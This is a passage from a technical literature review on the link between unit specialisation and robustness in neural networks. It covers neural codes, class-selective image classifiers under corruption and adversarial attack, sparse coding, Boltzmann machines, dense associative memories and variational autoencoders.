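Units can also be unreliable without failing completely. In the brain, for example, a neuron's response to the same object varies from moment to moment. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes whose neurons respond to single features with codes whose neurons respond to combinations of features.

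Suppose objects have K features, such as shape and colour, and each feature has n values. In a pure code, one neuron responds to everything red and another to everything square. In a mixed code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of values from O different features, such as red squares when O is 2. The mixed code has a group of neurons for every choice of O features, and each object activates one neuron in each group.

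A code is reliable if noise is unlikely to make one object's responses look like another's. This depends on the distance between the responses to the two most similar objects, which differ in a single feature:

1. Changing that feature affects only the groups that include it, and these are a fraction O/K of all groups.
2. In each affected group, one neuron switches off and another switches on, which adds 2 to the squared distance.
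3. The total energy, defined as the sum of the squared responses, equals the number of groups, because each has one active neuron.

Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives

squared distance per unit of energy = 2O/K

With six features, the ratio is 1/3 for a pure code and 2 for a fully mixed one. For the same energy, the squared distance between the most similar objects is therefore six times as large in the mixed code.

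The effect on errors is large because big random disturbances are much rarer than small ones. For three features with five values each, and a total response nine times as strong as the noise in each neuron, Johnston and colleagues' formula gives about one error in 700 for the pure code and one in 800,000 for a code of pairs.

This reliability requires more neurons. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, while a fully mixed one needs a million. The advantage disappears if noise changes a feature to a neighbouring value before the neurons respond, because all the codes then make equally many errors. Some other kinds of input noise harm certain mixed codes more. A fully mixed code's errors can also be larger, because it is as likely to confuse an angle of 90° with 180° as with 100°. When energy is scarce, a pure code can therefore have the smaller average squared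 error.

Specialised units are not necessarily less reliable. A neuron for red squares mixes two features, but it responds to fewer objects than a neuron for everything red, so its lifetime sparseness is higher. It responds only to objects that are both red and square, whereas a typical polysemantic unit might respond to anything that is either. Losing a neuron from the fully mixed code with six features would directly affect one object in a million, while losing the "red" neuron from the pure code would affect one in ten.

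The reliability also doesn't require narrow responses. Johnston and colleagues point out that we can rotate the code, replacing each neuron's response with a weighted sum of all the original responses. Almost every neuron then responds to almost every object, but the distances between objects stay the same. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every neuron, the rotated code is just as reliable as the original.

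## Are class-selective units and networks less robust in image classification?

"Specialised" here means class-selective. Image classifiers with higher average selectivity are less robust to corrupted images but more robust to adversarial attacks. The main evidence comes from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), who trained networks to be more or less selective and tested them on both.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

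Training minimised the following loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers and is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The second term uses the selectivity index. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. With α = −2, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.70 to the loss, while 0.12 adds 0.24.

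Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, because deeper layers have more units and would otherwise dominate the average. They left out the final layer, whose outputs have to be class-selective. They trained each network several times at each value of α, with different random seeds.

| Network | Training images | Seeds per setting | Corruption types on which lower selectivity helped |
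|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ResNet50 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 5 | 14 of 15 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 20 | 14 of 19 |

### Corrupted images

Each type of corruption came in five severities. In ResNet18, average accuracy over all types and severities rose from 13.5% without the extra term to 17% at α = −2, the best setting. Rewarding selectivity made little difference up to α = 1, but accuracy fell at higher values. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy much more in ResNet20.

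The gain of 3.5 percentage points in ResNet18 amounts to 26% more correct answers. Better accuracy on clean images can't explain most of it, because the largest gain on clean images *Selectivity considered harmful* reported for this kind of network was about 4% more correct answers.

To control for clean accuracy, Leavitt and Morcos also divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. Lowering selectivity still helped in all three networks, and the improvement in ResNet20 became larger. An earlier version of the work, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), found that this ratio improved on 12 of 15 types of corruption for ResNet18 and 15 of 19 for ResNet20.

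Raising selectivity is less clearly harmful on this measure. The most selective ResNet18 networks seemed to keep a larger share of their accuracy, but their clean accuracy was already so close to chance that it could not fall much further.

The Tiny ImageNet results are also harder to interpret because the corrupted test set uses different photographs from the ordinary one, although both show the same 200 classes. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from the new photographs, and low-selectivity networks might be better at classifying those. The CIFAR-10 test avoids this problem because its corrupted images are made from the ordinary test images.

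These experiments do not show the claimed trade-off for average-case perturbations, because strongly raising selectivity reduced accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

### Attacked images

The order reversed under adversarial attack. Leavitt and Morcos used a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, and a multi-step one, projected gradient descent. When the changes to the images were very small, the more selective networks did worse because they started with lower clean accuracy. As the changes grew, they became more accurate than the less selective networks, so they had lost fewer percentage points and a smaller share of their accuracy.

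The pattern appeared in all three networks, although it was less regular for the two most selective settings of ResNet20, whose clean accuracy had dropped a lot. One sentence in the paper reverses the order, but its abstract and figures both show that selectivity increased robustness to attack. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) summarises the finding the same way.

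This is the reverse of the claim, since the more selective networks were less useful on clean images but more robust to worst-case perturbations.

Both attacks follow gradients, so inactive units may have kept them from finding some weaknesses, a problem called gradient masking. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos created attacked images using networks trained without the extra term, then tested the other networks on them. The more selective networks still did better when the attacks were strong.

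Gradient masking therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. An attack designed for one network is usually weaker against another, so a highly selective network may resist it just because the two networks differ.

The repeated attack may also have been weak. It could change each colour value by up to 16 of 255 levels, but each step had a size of only 0.0001. If the step size is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with the limit at 16/255, the attack would need more than 600 steps to reach that limit. The 40 steps used in one of the paper's analyses would change a colour value by only about one level. We therefore don't know whether the advantage would hold against a repeated attack that used all 16 levels.

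Leavitt and Morcos also tested ResNet18 and ResNet50 on 2,957 images from ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Accuracy was about the same at every level of selectivity, so the benefit under attack did not extend to these photographs.

### Other ways to make units specialise

An attack that doesn't use gradients avoids gradient masking. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, ran two such attacks on a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the attacker sees only the network's output probabilities. One attack changes a single pixel, and the other searches for a few pixels to change.

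To make units class-specific, the researchers gave each unit in the last convolutional layer one gate per class. In every third pass through the training data, they multiplied each unit's response by its gate for the image's true class, so units assigned to other classes contributed little or nothing. The network learned the assignments during training, and the researchers removed the gates for testing.

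The one-pixel attack succeeded on 14% of images for the ordinary network and 2% for the class-specific one. The local search attack succeeded on 15% and 2%, respectively. Liang and colleagues report a single success rate for each case, without a margin of error, but the differences agree with the result of Leavitt and Morcos.

In this case, selectivity didn't reduce clean accuracy, which was 91.9% with the gates and 91.7% without them. One possible reason is that Liang and colleagues changed only one layer and let similar classes share units, while Leavitt and Morcos raised selectivity throughout the network. On ImageNet, however, the gates lowered a ResNet18's accuracy from 69.8% to 67.8%.

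The same CIFAR-10 network was less robust to ablation than an ordinary network. When Liang and colleagues removed the units assigned to the class "plane", it could no longer recognise planes. The ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its units that responded most to planes. The units for different classes had less in common in the class-specific network, so the remaining units could not replace the missing ones. Selectivity can therefore make a network more robust to one kind of disturbance and less robust to another.

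*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) found the opposite effect under attack for units that specialised in one part of an object, such as a bird's head. The networks had to distinguish birds from random images, and the attacker looked for a small change to the image that would cause an error. A network is more robust if the change needed is larger on average.

| Network | Average change, ordinary units | Average change, part-specific units | Difference |
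|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 0.00302 | 0.00243 | −20% |
| VGG-S | 0.00305 | 0.00266 | −13% |
| VGG-16 | 0.00293 | 0.00280 | −4% |

The differences are small compared with the reported spread, which was between 0.0012 and 0.0015. But single units became clearly more useful. When the researchers classified images using only one unit at a time, average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 80.2% in VGG-M and from 72.1% to 82.4% in VGG-16. This is close to the claimed trade-off, since the units are more useful but the network is somewhat more fragile. The paper attributes the fragility to the loss of texture, because the specialised units represented only object parts.

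The conflict with the other two experiments may come from different kinds of specialisation. A detector for birds' heads ignores information that a detector for birds can use, such as the texture of feathers. The attacks also differed. One limited how much each pixel could change, another changed only a few pixels, and the third measured the total squared change. We can't tell which difference matters, because nobody appears to have run all three attacks on all three kinds of network.

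### Does robust training change selectivity?

Leavitt and Morcos also reversed the experiment by training networks to be robust and measuring the resulting selectivity. To improve robustness to corruption, they used AugMix, which shows a network random mixtures of altered images and trains it to give the same answer for each version. This lowered average selectivity about as much as setting α between −0.1 and −0.2.

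Adversarial training raised selectivity, and more steps in the training attack raised it further. Adversarial training also left some units permanently inactive. These units have a selectivity index of 0 and pull the average down, so the steady increase appeared only after Leavitt and Morcos excluded them.

They conclude that selectivity and robustness affect each other. The reverse tests are weaker evidence than the original ones, because AugMix and adversarial training change much more than robustness. Either method could alter selectivity directly through its training images.

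On larger datasets, adversarial training may also produce units that detect simpler features. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks had smoother filters, which block noise in single pixels, and substantially more units that detect colours and textures. Many classes share a colour or texture, so these units need not be class-selective. The study labelled units by concept and did not use the selectivity index, so its findings do not directly contradict those of Leavitt and Morcos, but they suggest that a network can become more robust by learning simpler features.

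### Why would the two disturbances have opposite effects?

Leavitt and Morcos base their explanation on three measurements. The first is the input-output Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes for a tiny change in each pixel. In all three networks, its overall size decreased as selectivity increased, so a small attack changes the outputs of a more selective network less.

The Jacobian describes only tiny changes to an image, while fog or blur can change many pixels by a large amount. So selective networks may not do better on corrupted images, even though the Jacobian alone suggests they would do better there too.

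The second measurement concerns single units. For each unit and image, Leavitt and Morcos calculated the length of the gradient, which shows how strongly small changes in the pixels can affect the unit's response. They then calculated each unit's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of these lengths across images divided by their mean. For example, a unit with gradient lengths of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four images has a coefficient of 0, while a unit with lengths of 0, 0, 0 and 4 has the same mean of 1 but a coefficient of 1.73.

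Units in selective networks had higher coefficients. Leavitt and Morcos infer that an attacker can affect such units on some images but not on others, while units in low-selectivity networks are easier to affect on almost any image. However, the coefficient is partly a measure of selectivity itself, because a unit that is inactive for most classes will often have a gradient near zero for them, which makes its gradient vary a lot between images.

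The third measurement is the dimensionality of the change that a perturbation causes in a layer:

1. Record every unit's response to the clean images and to the perturbed versions of the same images.
2. Subtract one set of responses from the other.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of units that capture most of the variation in these differences.
4. Count how many combinations are needed to capture 95% of the variation, and divide by the number of units.

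A low result means that the perturbation moves the units along only a few shared directions. Both kinds of perturbation caused higher-dimensional changes in low-selectivity networks. In early layers, attacks increased dimensionality much more than corruption did. The results were similar with thresholds of 90% and 99%, and with a method that allows for curved patterns in the data.

According to Leavitt and Morcos, a low-selectivity network is more vulnerable to attack because the attacker has more directions to choose from and can pick the ones that affect the answer. Corruption also moves the units along many directions, but it doesn't target those that affect the answer. This account fits the measurements, but the experiments manipulated selectivity, not dimensionality, so lower dimensionality could be a side effect of selectivity rather than the cause of the robustness.

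The benefit of low selectivity on corrupted images also depends on spreading information over many units, which dilutes the disturbance. Suppose a selective network relies on one unit for a class, while a low-selectivity network averages 25 units that are each twice as sensitive. A corruption that typically moves the selective unit by 0.5 moves each of the 25 units by 1. If these movements are independent, they partly cancel, so the average typically moves by 0.2. An attacker can push all 25 units in the same direction, which moves the average by 1, compared with 0.5 for the selective unit. The low-selectivity network is then more robust to corruption but less robust to attack. Real corruptions affect many units in similar ways, so the benefit of averaging would be smaller than in this example.

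### Are the selective units themselves brittle?

The selectivity experiments compare whole networks, so they can't show that the selective units are the ones that fail. For example, two networks could contain the same two kinds of unit in different proportions.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units that are selective | 80% | 20% |
| Usefulness that selective units lose in fog | 30% | 10% |
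| Usefulness that other units lose in fog | 40% | 20% |
| Average loss over all units | 32% | 18% |

The network with more selective units is more fragile, but in both networks, the selective units are more robust than the unselective ones. This can happen because the training penalty changes every weight, including those of the unselective units. Similarly, a network that is more robust to attacks could still contain selective units that are more fragile than its other units.

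Leavitt and Morcos calculated the selectivity and gradients of individual units but report only averages for layers and networks. Comparing the two measures across units within each layer would be a first test of whether selective units are more sensitive, without training new networks. A full test would also have to compare units that are equally useful.

Klindt and colleagues compared units within one network in 2023, but they measured interpretability rather than class selectivity. They scored each of the 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 by how similar the five images that activated it most were to one another. They then added random noise to the input and recorded the largest change in each neuron's response. More interpretable neurons tended to be less sensitive to noise, though the relationship was weak but statistically significant.

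A related test used directions in the layer's activity, each combining several neurons. More interpretable directions tended to have smaller gradients at the images that activated them most, but the rank correlation was only −0.18, so interpretability accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranking. The noise test may also partly reflect the scale of each neuron's responses. Klindt and colleagues suggest that interpretable neurons should also resist attacks, but tested only noise.

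Their result is evidence against specialised units being generally brittle. It is consistent with the finding on corrupted images, because an early neuron can respond to a single colour or pattern without preferring any class.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that successful attacks lowered average activity in the neurons most important for the true class and raised it in those most important for the wrong class that the network chose. We would expect this, since an attack can change the network's answer only by changing the activity of the units that determine it. The comparison doesn't show whether less selective units change less.

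*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) tested whether a few highly sensitive recording sites in monkeys accounted for the average sensitivity to attack. It found that all the sites were similarly sensitive, but there were so few that a modest link between selectivity and sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

More recent evidence suggests that the features that produce a selective response matter more for robustness than how selective the response is. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used image networks to predict activity in areas of the human brain that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. Each prediction was a weighted sum of the activations of a network's units. Image changes too small for people to see could push an ordinary network's prediction far outside its normal range.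 Predictions from adversarially trained networks were much more stable but about as accurate on unaltered images.

The brain areas were the same in both cases, so the predictions had to match equally selective responses. A selective response can therefore be fragile or fairly robust, depending on the features the network uses to compute it. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not compare selective units with unselective ones.

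### Larger networks and transformers

Leavitt and Morcos warn that their findings may not extend beyond convolutional networks trained to classify images. No study from 2021 to 2026 appears to have repeated their robustness tests on larger networks or on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

One obstacle to using the penalty on ImageNet is the number of classes. The penalty depends on each unit's mean response to every class, which is estimated from one batch of images at a time during training. For ResNet18, a batch of 4,096 images contained about 20 from each of the 200 classes. Having about 20 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require a batch of about 20,000.

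*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) penalised selectivity in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but its results concern learning and ablation. Applying the penalty from the start made networks significantly less accurate, while starting it after five passes through the training data left accuracy about the same as without it. Ablating selective units did more damage early in training than later.

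If selective units help mainly early in training, penalising selectivity only later might improve robustness to corruption on ImageNet without reducing clean accuracy. Testing networks trained this way on corrupted and attacked images would show whether the opposite effects found in 2020 also occur at this scale.

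## Does the pattern hold in sparse coding, Boltzmann machines and variational autoencoders?

In image classifiers, higher class selectivity was associated with more robustness to adversarial perturbations and less robustness to corruptions such as blur or fog. Sparse coding, Boltzmann machines and autoencoders mostly learn to describe their data rather than label it, and each makes its units specialise in a different way. Most experiments on these models used adversarial perturbations, so there is little evidence about how specialisation affects their robustness to corruptions.

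### Competition in sparse coding

A unit in an ordinary layer works as a filter. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and outputs whatever exceeds a threshold, regardless of what the other units do. In sparse coding, the units compete to explain the image. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied a version that works in four steps:

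1. Each unit measures how well its pattern of weights matches the image.
2. Each active unit inhibits the others, in proportion to its own response and to the overlap between the two patterns.
3. Each unit subtracts the inhibition from its match and outputs whatever exceeds the threshold.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the responses settle.

The settled responses minimise

½‖image − rebuilt image‖² + λ Σ|a|

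where a is each unit's response, and λ is both the threshold and the strength of the penalty on activity.

For example, suppose images have two pixels. Unit A's pattern is (1, 0) and unit B's is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The threshold is 0.1.

| Image | Filters: A, B | Competing units: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), which is A's pattern | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), which is B's pattern | 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 0.9 |
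| (1, 0.5), which is A's pattern plus a change in the second pixel | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.56, 0.56 |

Competition makes the units more selective. As a filter alone, A gives more than half of its full response to B's pattern. With competition, B's response of 0.9 inhibits A by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which leaves A with 0.06, below the threshold.

In the last row, the image differs from A's pattern only in a pixel that A gives no weight. The filter's response stays the same, but the competing unit's response falls from 0.9 to 0.56 because B now explains part of the image. A competing unit is therefore harder to activate with the wrong image, but its response can weaken after a change that a filter would ignore.

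A's response can also be more sensitive than the filter's to small changes in the image. When both units are active, a small change can alter A's response by up to 1.25 times the length of the change, compared with at most 1 times for the filter. For two active units with overlap μ, the factor for A is 1/√(1 − μ²). It reaches 3.2 at an overlap of 0.95, because A's response then depends on a small difference between two similar patterns.

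Competition also changes the direction of an attack. The quickest way to raise a filter's response is to add more of its pattern, whatever else is in the image. To raise a competing unit's response, the attacker also has to remove the parts of the image that other units explain, so the image comes to resemble the unit's pattern. Paiton and colleagues checked the geometry behind this argument for 100 units, using 600 two-dimensional slices of image space for each. In nearly all the slices relevant to the data, a unit's response fell as the image moved away from its pattern. The effect was stronger in networks with more units.

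To isolate the effect of competition on selectivity, the researchers gave a linear network the same weights as a sparse coding network. For each unit, they counted how many of 100,000 natural image patches produced at least half of its strongest response. The sparse coding units, which compete, responded to fewer patches, and those patches more closely resembled the units' patterns. "Specialised" here means that a unit responds to few images, whether or not those images belong to one class.

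Paiton and colleagues then attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and of greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Half of the classifiers had a sparse coding layer as their first layer, and the others had an ordinary one. The two kinds had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. The attacker could change an image as much as needed to make the classifier 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong class. In all but one comparison, the networks with sparse coding required a larger average change. The advantage was smaller for photographs and for deeper classifiers.

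The gain may not come from competition alone. The sparse coding layer learned its patterns without labels and the ordinary layer learned with them, so the two networks also detected different features. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument predicts the direction of an attack but not its size. They did not test random noise, but they cite earlier work in which sparse coding was robust to it. If that result holds here, this kind of selectivity may help against both attacks and noise, unlike class selectivity in image classifiers.

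### How overlap limits robustness

Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, prove a guarantee for individual units. Basis pursuit is another name for finding a sparse code by minimising the expression above. Suppose that a clean image is an exact sum of a few patterns, that these patterns are linearly independent, and that μ is the largest overlap between any two patterns in the dictionary. In the simplest case, the guarantee has two conditions:

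- Among the patterns that overlap with any given pattern, including itself, at most (1 + 1/μ)/3 are active.
- λ is three times the size of the perturbation, measured as its greatest Euclidean length within the pixels that one pattern covers.

The perturbation then can't activate any unit that was silent on the clean image. It changes each unit's response by less than 6/(1 + μ) times the perturbation's size, so any unit whose clean response was larger than that stays active, while weaker units may fall silent. As in the two-pixel example, it is easier to silence a unit than to activate it falsely.

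The first condition is strict. It allows three active patterns in each overlapping set when the overlap is 0.1, and only one when the overlap is 0.5. Szeghy and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of units and to networks with several layers.

A classifier needs a further guarantee, because many small changes in the code could add up to a different answer. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, prove that a change of Euclidean length ν cannot alter the predicted class if

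ν ≤ τ/2 and ν ≤ ρ√(1 − η)/c

A silent unit switches on when its pattern's match with the unexplained part of the image reaches λ, and the encoder gap, τ, measures how far the silent units are from that threshold. The margin, ρ, is the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, and c is the largest distance between the weights of any two classes. The last quantity, η, measures overlap within sets of s patterns and is at most (s − 1)μ. With η at this limit and sets of five patterns, raising μ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers √(1 − η) from 0.77 to 0.45, so the classifier needs a much larger margin for the same guarantee.

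The gap can't exceed the penalty λ, so the guarantee never covers a change longer than λ/2. Sulam and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with λ at 0.2 and 0.3, so the upper limits were 0.1 and 0.15 for images scaled to a length of at most 1. The larger λ allowed guarantees against larger attacks, but it simplified the code and reduced accuracy.

A stronger penalty leaves fewer units active for each image, so the average unit responds to fewer images. These narrower units are less useful and more robust, the opposite of the claimed trade-off. However, a guarantee is only a lower limit on robustness, so the actual robustness of the two classifiers may differ by less than their guarantees do.

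Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, applied competition to deeper networks. They treated an ordinary layer as a rough, one-step solution to a sparse coding problem and added further steps in which the units inhibit one another. On CIFAR-10, networks with these steps were more accurate under attack than ordinary ones. As training continued, accuracy under attack declined in the ordinary networks but kept improving in those with competition.

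If each layer settles before the next one begins, errors build up from layer to layer. Cazenavette and colleagues avoided this by updating all the layers together. Adding connections that skip layers lowered the overlap across the whole network and made it more robust still. But they tested robustness with only a single-step attack and did not measure how selective the units became.

### Narrow features in Boltzmann machines

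We can test input-sparse units in Boltzmann machines on data whose true structure we know. *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* used 36,000 artificial proteins, each a chain of 27 amino acids that folds into the same shape on a 3 × 3 × 3 grid. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein influence each other, so a feature that links two touching sites probably reflects a real interaction.

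The study gave each model 100 latent units. Besides the restricted Boltzmann machine, the models included principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for combinations of inputs that vary independently. PCA and ICA mostly produced features spread over the whole protein. The other models had a penalty that encouraged sparse weights. The table shows how many of their two-site and three-site features matched contacts in the folded protein.

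| Model with sparse weights | Two-site features | Three-site features |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 47 of 49 | 16 of 18 |
| PCA | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Autoencoder trained on noisy inputs | 20 of 29 | 7 of 19 |
| Variational autoencoder, linear encoder | 8 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Variational autoencoder, nonlinear encoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

Only 28 of the 351 possible pairs of sites touch, so a random pair would match a contact 8% of the time. Even sparse PCA did much better, but 40% of its two-site features did not match a contact. Sparse weights therefore do not guarantee that a unit corresponds to something real. Some of these mismatches could still be meaningful, because sites that don't touch can be related. For example, two distant sites often had the same charge because this kept the protein from folding into a competing shape in which they would touch.

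The paper attributes most of the errors to the task. PCA has to rebuild the whole protein from its code, so it saves space by grouping sites, even ones that do not interact. Boltzmann machines and variational autoencoders have noisy codes and do not have to record every detail, so their units can mainly encode relationships between sites. The variational autoencoder had few false features but used only about 20 of its 100 latent units.

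A unit that responds to a single site can be a sign of noise. To see what the models learn when sites are unrelated, the researchers shuffled each site's amino acids across the proteins, which kept the amino acid frequencies at each site but removed all links between sites. With enough shuffled data, a model should learn only disconnected units and weak single-site ones. PCA and ICA learned a single-site unit even from the original data, for site 24, which varied between two amino acids independently of the rest of the protein. The Boltzmann machine never learned a hidden unit like this, because it has separate parameters for the frequencies at each site.

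Such a unit is noise only if we want to know how the sites interact. It would still predict a label well if that label depended on site 24 alone.

The researchers also used the shuffled data to test robustness to finite samples. They trained every model five times with different seeds, on either the original or the shuffled data, and compared the importance of the resulting features. In Boltzmann machines and variational autoencoders, features from the original data were clearly more important than those from the shuffled data. In PCA and ICA, only a handful of features from the original data were more important, and sparse weights raised that number only slightly.

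The Boltzmann machine passed this test both with and without the penalty for dense weights. Its robustness therefore didn't depend on input sparsity, and the paper attributes it to the noisy code. The test doesn't fully measure reproducibility because it compares the overall importance of features, not whether each unit reappears.

The study also varied the penalty directly. As the weights became sparser, the probability that the Boltzmann machine assigned to new proteins fell only slightly at first, then dropped abruptly once the hidden units could no longer represent all the important interactions. Until then, making the units narrower reduced their usefulness only slightly.

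Adding hidden units had a similar effect. Features became narrower until the machine had about 100 hidden units, at which point a typical unit was linked to two sites. Beyond that, the extra units mostly duplicated existing ones. We expect a machine with these duplicates to withstand the loss of a single hidden unit well, even though all its units are narrow, but the study did not include ablation.

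### Units that become prototypes

An associative memory stores patterns and recalls the one that best matches its input. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) used one with 2,000 learned patterns to classify handwritten digits. The network raises each positive match to a power n before combining the matches into a score for each digit.

The power n determines whether many weaker matches can outweigh one strong match. Suppose that one pattern matches an image with a strength of 1 and supports the digit 3, while ten patterns each match with a strength of 0.9 and support the digit 8. The single pattern contributes 1 whatever the power, while the ten contribute a total of 8.1 when n = 2 but only 0.42 when n = 30, so raising the power changes the favoured digit from 8 to 3.

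Training adapted the units to this rule. At low powers, each unit detected a feature that helped to recognise several digits. At high powers, most units became prototypes that each resembled a whole digit of one class. These prototypes are class-selective but not input-sparse, because each spans the image.

Specialisation did not improve accuracy. The error on clean test images was 1.51% with n = 2, 1.44% with n = 3, 1.61% with n = 20 and 1.80% with n = 30.

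Krotov and Hopfield attacked each network by gradually changing the test images until the network just switched to its second-choice class. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images made to fool the n = 2 and n = 3 networks. But every network misclassified nearly all the images made to fool it. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) also notes this limit.

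The prototype network (n = 30) resisted images made to fool the networks with low powers, but images made to fool it also fooled those networks. A difference between the networks could explain the resistance, as with selective image classifiers, but it would not explain this asymmetry. For low powers, the attacked digit looked like the original with a little speckled noise, while for n = 30 it looked like a blend of two digits. The prototype network therefore seems to require larger, more meaningful changes, but Krotov and Hopfield judged this by eye and did not report the sizes of the changes.

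Another test started from random noise and changed it until each network recognised a digit. With n = 2, the resulting images still looked meaningless to a person, although the network was 98.5% confident in its answer. The n = 20 and n = 30 networks were only about 10% confident about the same images, the same as guessing among ten digits.

The power changes how the whole network combines its units, so the experiment doesn't isolate specialisation. When Krotov and Hopfield used high powers as the activation function in ordinary deep networks, robustness improved, but less than in the associative memory. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) warns against assuming that other networks with high powers are robust.

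Recent theory shows that robustness also depends on how much the memory stores. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) considers an attacker who repeatedly flips neurons while the network is recalling a pattern. It predicts that recall survives if the share of neurons flipped in each round stays below

½(γ − n(n − 1)α)

Here γ is the initial overlap with the stored pattern, and α is the number of stored patterns relative to the network's capacity. With γ = 0.6, α = 0.005 and n = 3, the limit is 28.5%. Raising n to 5 at the same α lowers the limit to 25%, although the network then stores far more patterns.

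### Penalising sensitivity in autoencoders

Rifai and colleagues introduced the contractive autoencoder in 2011. It makes the trade-off between usefulness and robustness explicit by minimising

reconstruction error + λ Σ(∂h/∂x)²

The penalty squares how much each latent unit h changes in response to a small change in each input x, then sums over all units and inputs. Reconstruction requires units to respond to differences between examples, but the penalty discourages them from responding to anything.

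A simple case shows which differences the units give up. Suppose that one linear unit encodes one direction in which the data vary, with variance v. The encoder multiplies the input by w, and the decoder multiplies the result by w again. The loss is then v(1 − w²)² + λw², which is lowest at

w² = 1 − λ/(2v)

or at zero if v is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5 and a variance of 1, w² falls from 1 to 0.75, and the autoencoder loses 6% of the variance. With a variance of 0.2, w is zero. The unit is then completely robust to changes in that direction, but the code no longer contains any information about it. If that direction predicts the label, the code has lost usefulness in exchange for robustness.

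The encoder and decoder have to share their weights in this example. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the encoder's weights and enlarging the decoder's to compensate.

The penalty reduces sensitivity without targeting specialisation. A unit with one weight of 1 and a unit with 100 weights of 0.1 receive the same penalty, because their gradients have the same Euclidean length. The penalty also applies only to tiny changes around the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to larger ones.

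### Does disentangling the latents help?

Variational autoencoders can be trained with a penalty meant to make each latent unit represent one factor, such as the rotation of a face. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) penalised total correlation, which measures how far the latent units are from statistical independence. They multiplied the penalty by a factor β, and β = 1 gives an ordinary variational autoencoder.

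The attacker looked for a small change to one image that would give it nearly the same code as a chosen target image, so that the decoder would produce something like the target. On images of simple shapes, chairs and faces, a higher β made it harder to match the target's code. In many cases the benefit began to shrink when β became too large.

Willetts and colleagues argue that the penalty made the model more robust by increasing the noise that the encoder adds to the code. With almost no noise, the decoder can work like a lookup table that maps neighbouring codes to completely different images, so a small change in the code can completely change the output. More noise makes neighbouring codes hard to tell apart, so the decoder has to map them to similar images.

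The penalty made reconstructions less detailed. In photographs of celebrities, for example, the penalised model lost many of the finer facial features. To reduce this loss of detail, the researchers built a hierarchical model with several layers of latent units and applied the penalty to the top layer. They also trained classifiers on the latent codes and measured the classifiers' accuracy when an attacker aimed for an image of another class.

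| Images | Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Ordinary | 72% | 15% |
| House numbers | Penalised | 69% | 46% |
| House numbers | Hierarchical and penalised | 78% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 57% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Penalised | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hierarchical and penalised | 48% | 39% |

With a single layer, the penalty made the code less useful on clean images but more robust. On house numbers, the ordinary model lost 79% of its accuracy under attack, and the penalised one lost 33%. The hierarchical model avoided the trade-off on house numbers but not on CIFAR-10.

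The experiment varied the strength of a penalty designed to produce specialised units, but the gains in robustness seem to have come from a smoother, noisier code, so they are not evidence that specialised units are robust. Willetts and colleagues report that the gains did not generally come from any noticeable improvement in disentanglement. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) also concludes that such penalties can make a model more robust whether or not its latent units represent separate factors.

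The hierarchical model also shows the value of letting the decoder read more than one layer of latent units. In an earlier design, the decoder read only the bottom layer, and the penalty did not make the model as robust as expected. Willetts and colleagues suggest that this was because an attacker only had to manipulate that one layer. In the final design, the decoder read every layer.

### Evolved networks

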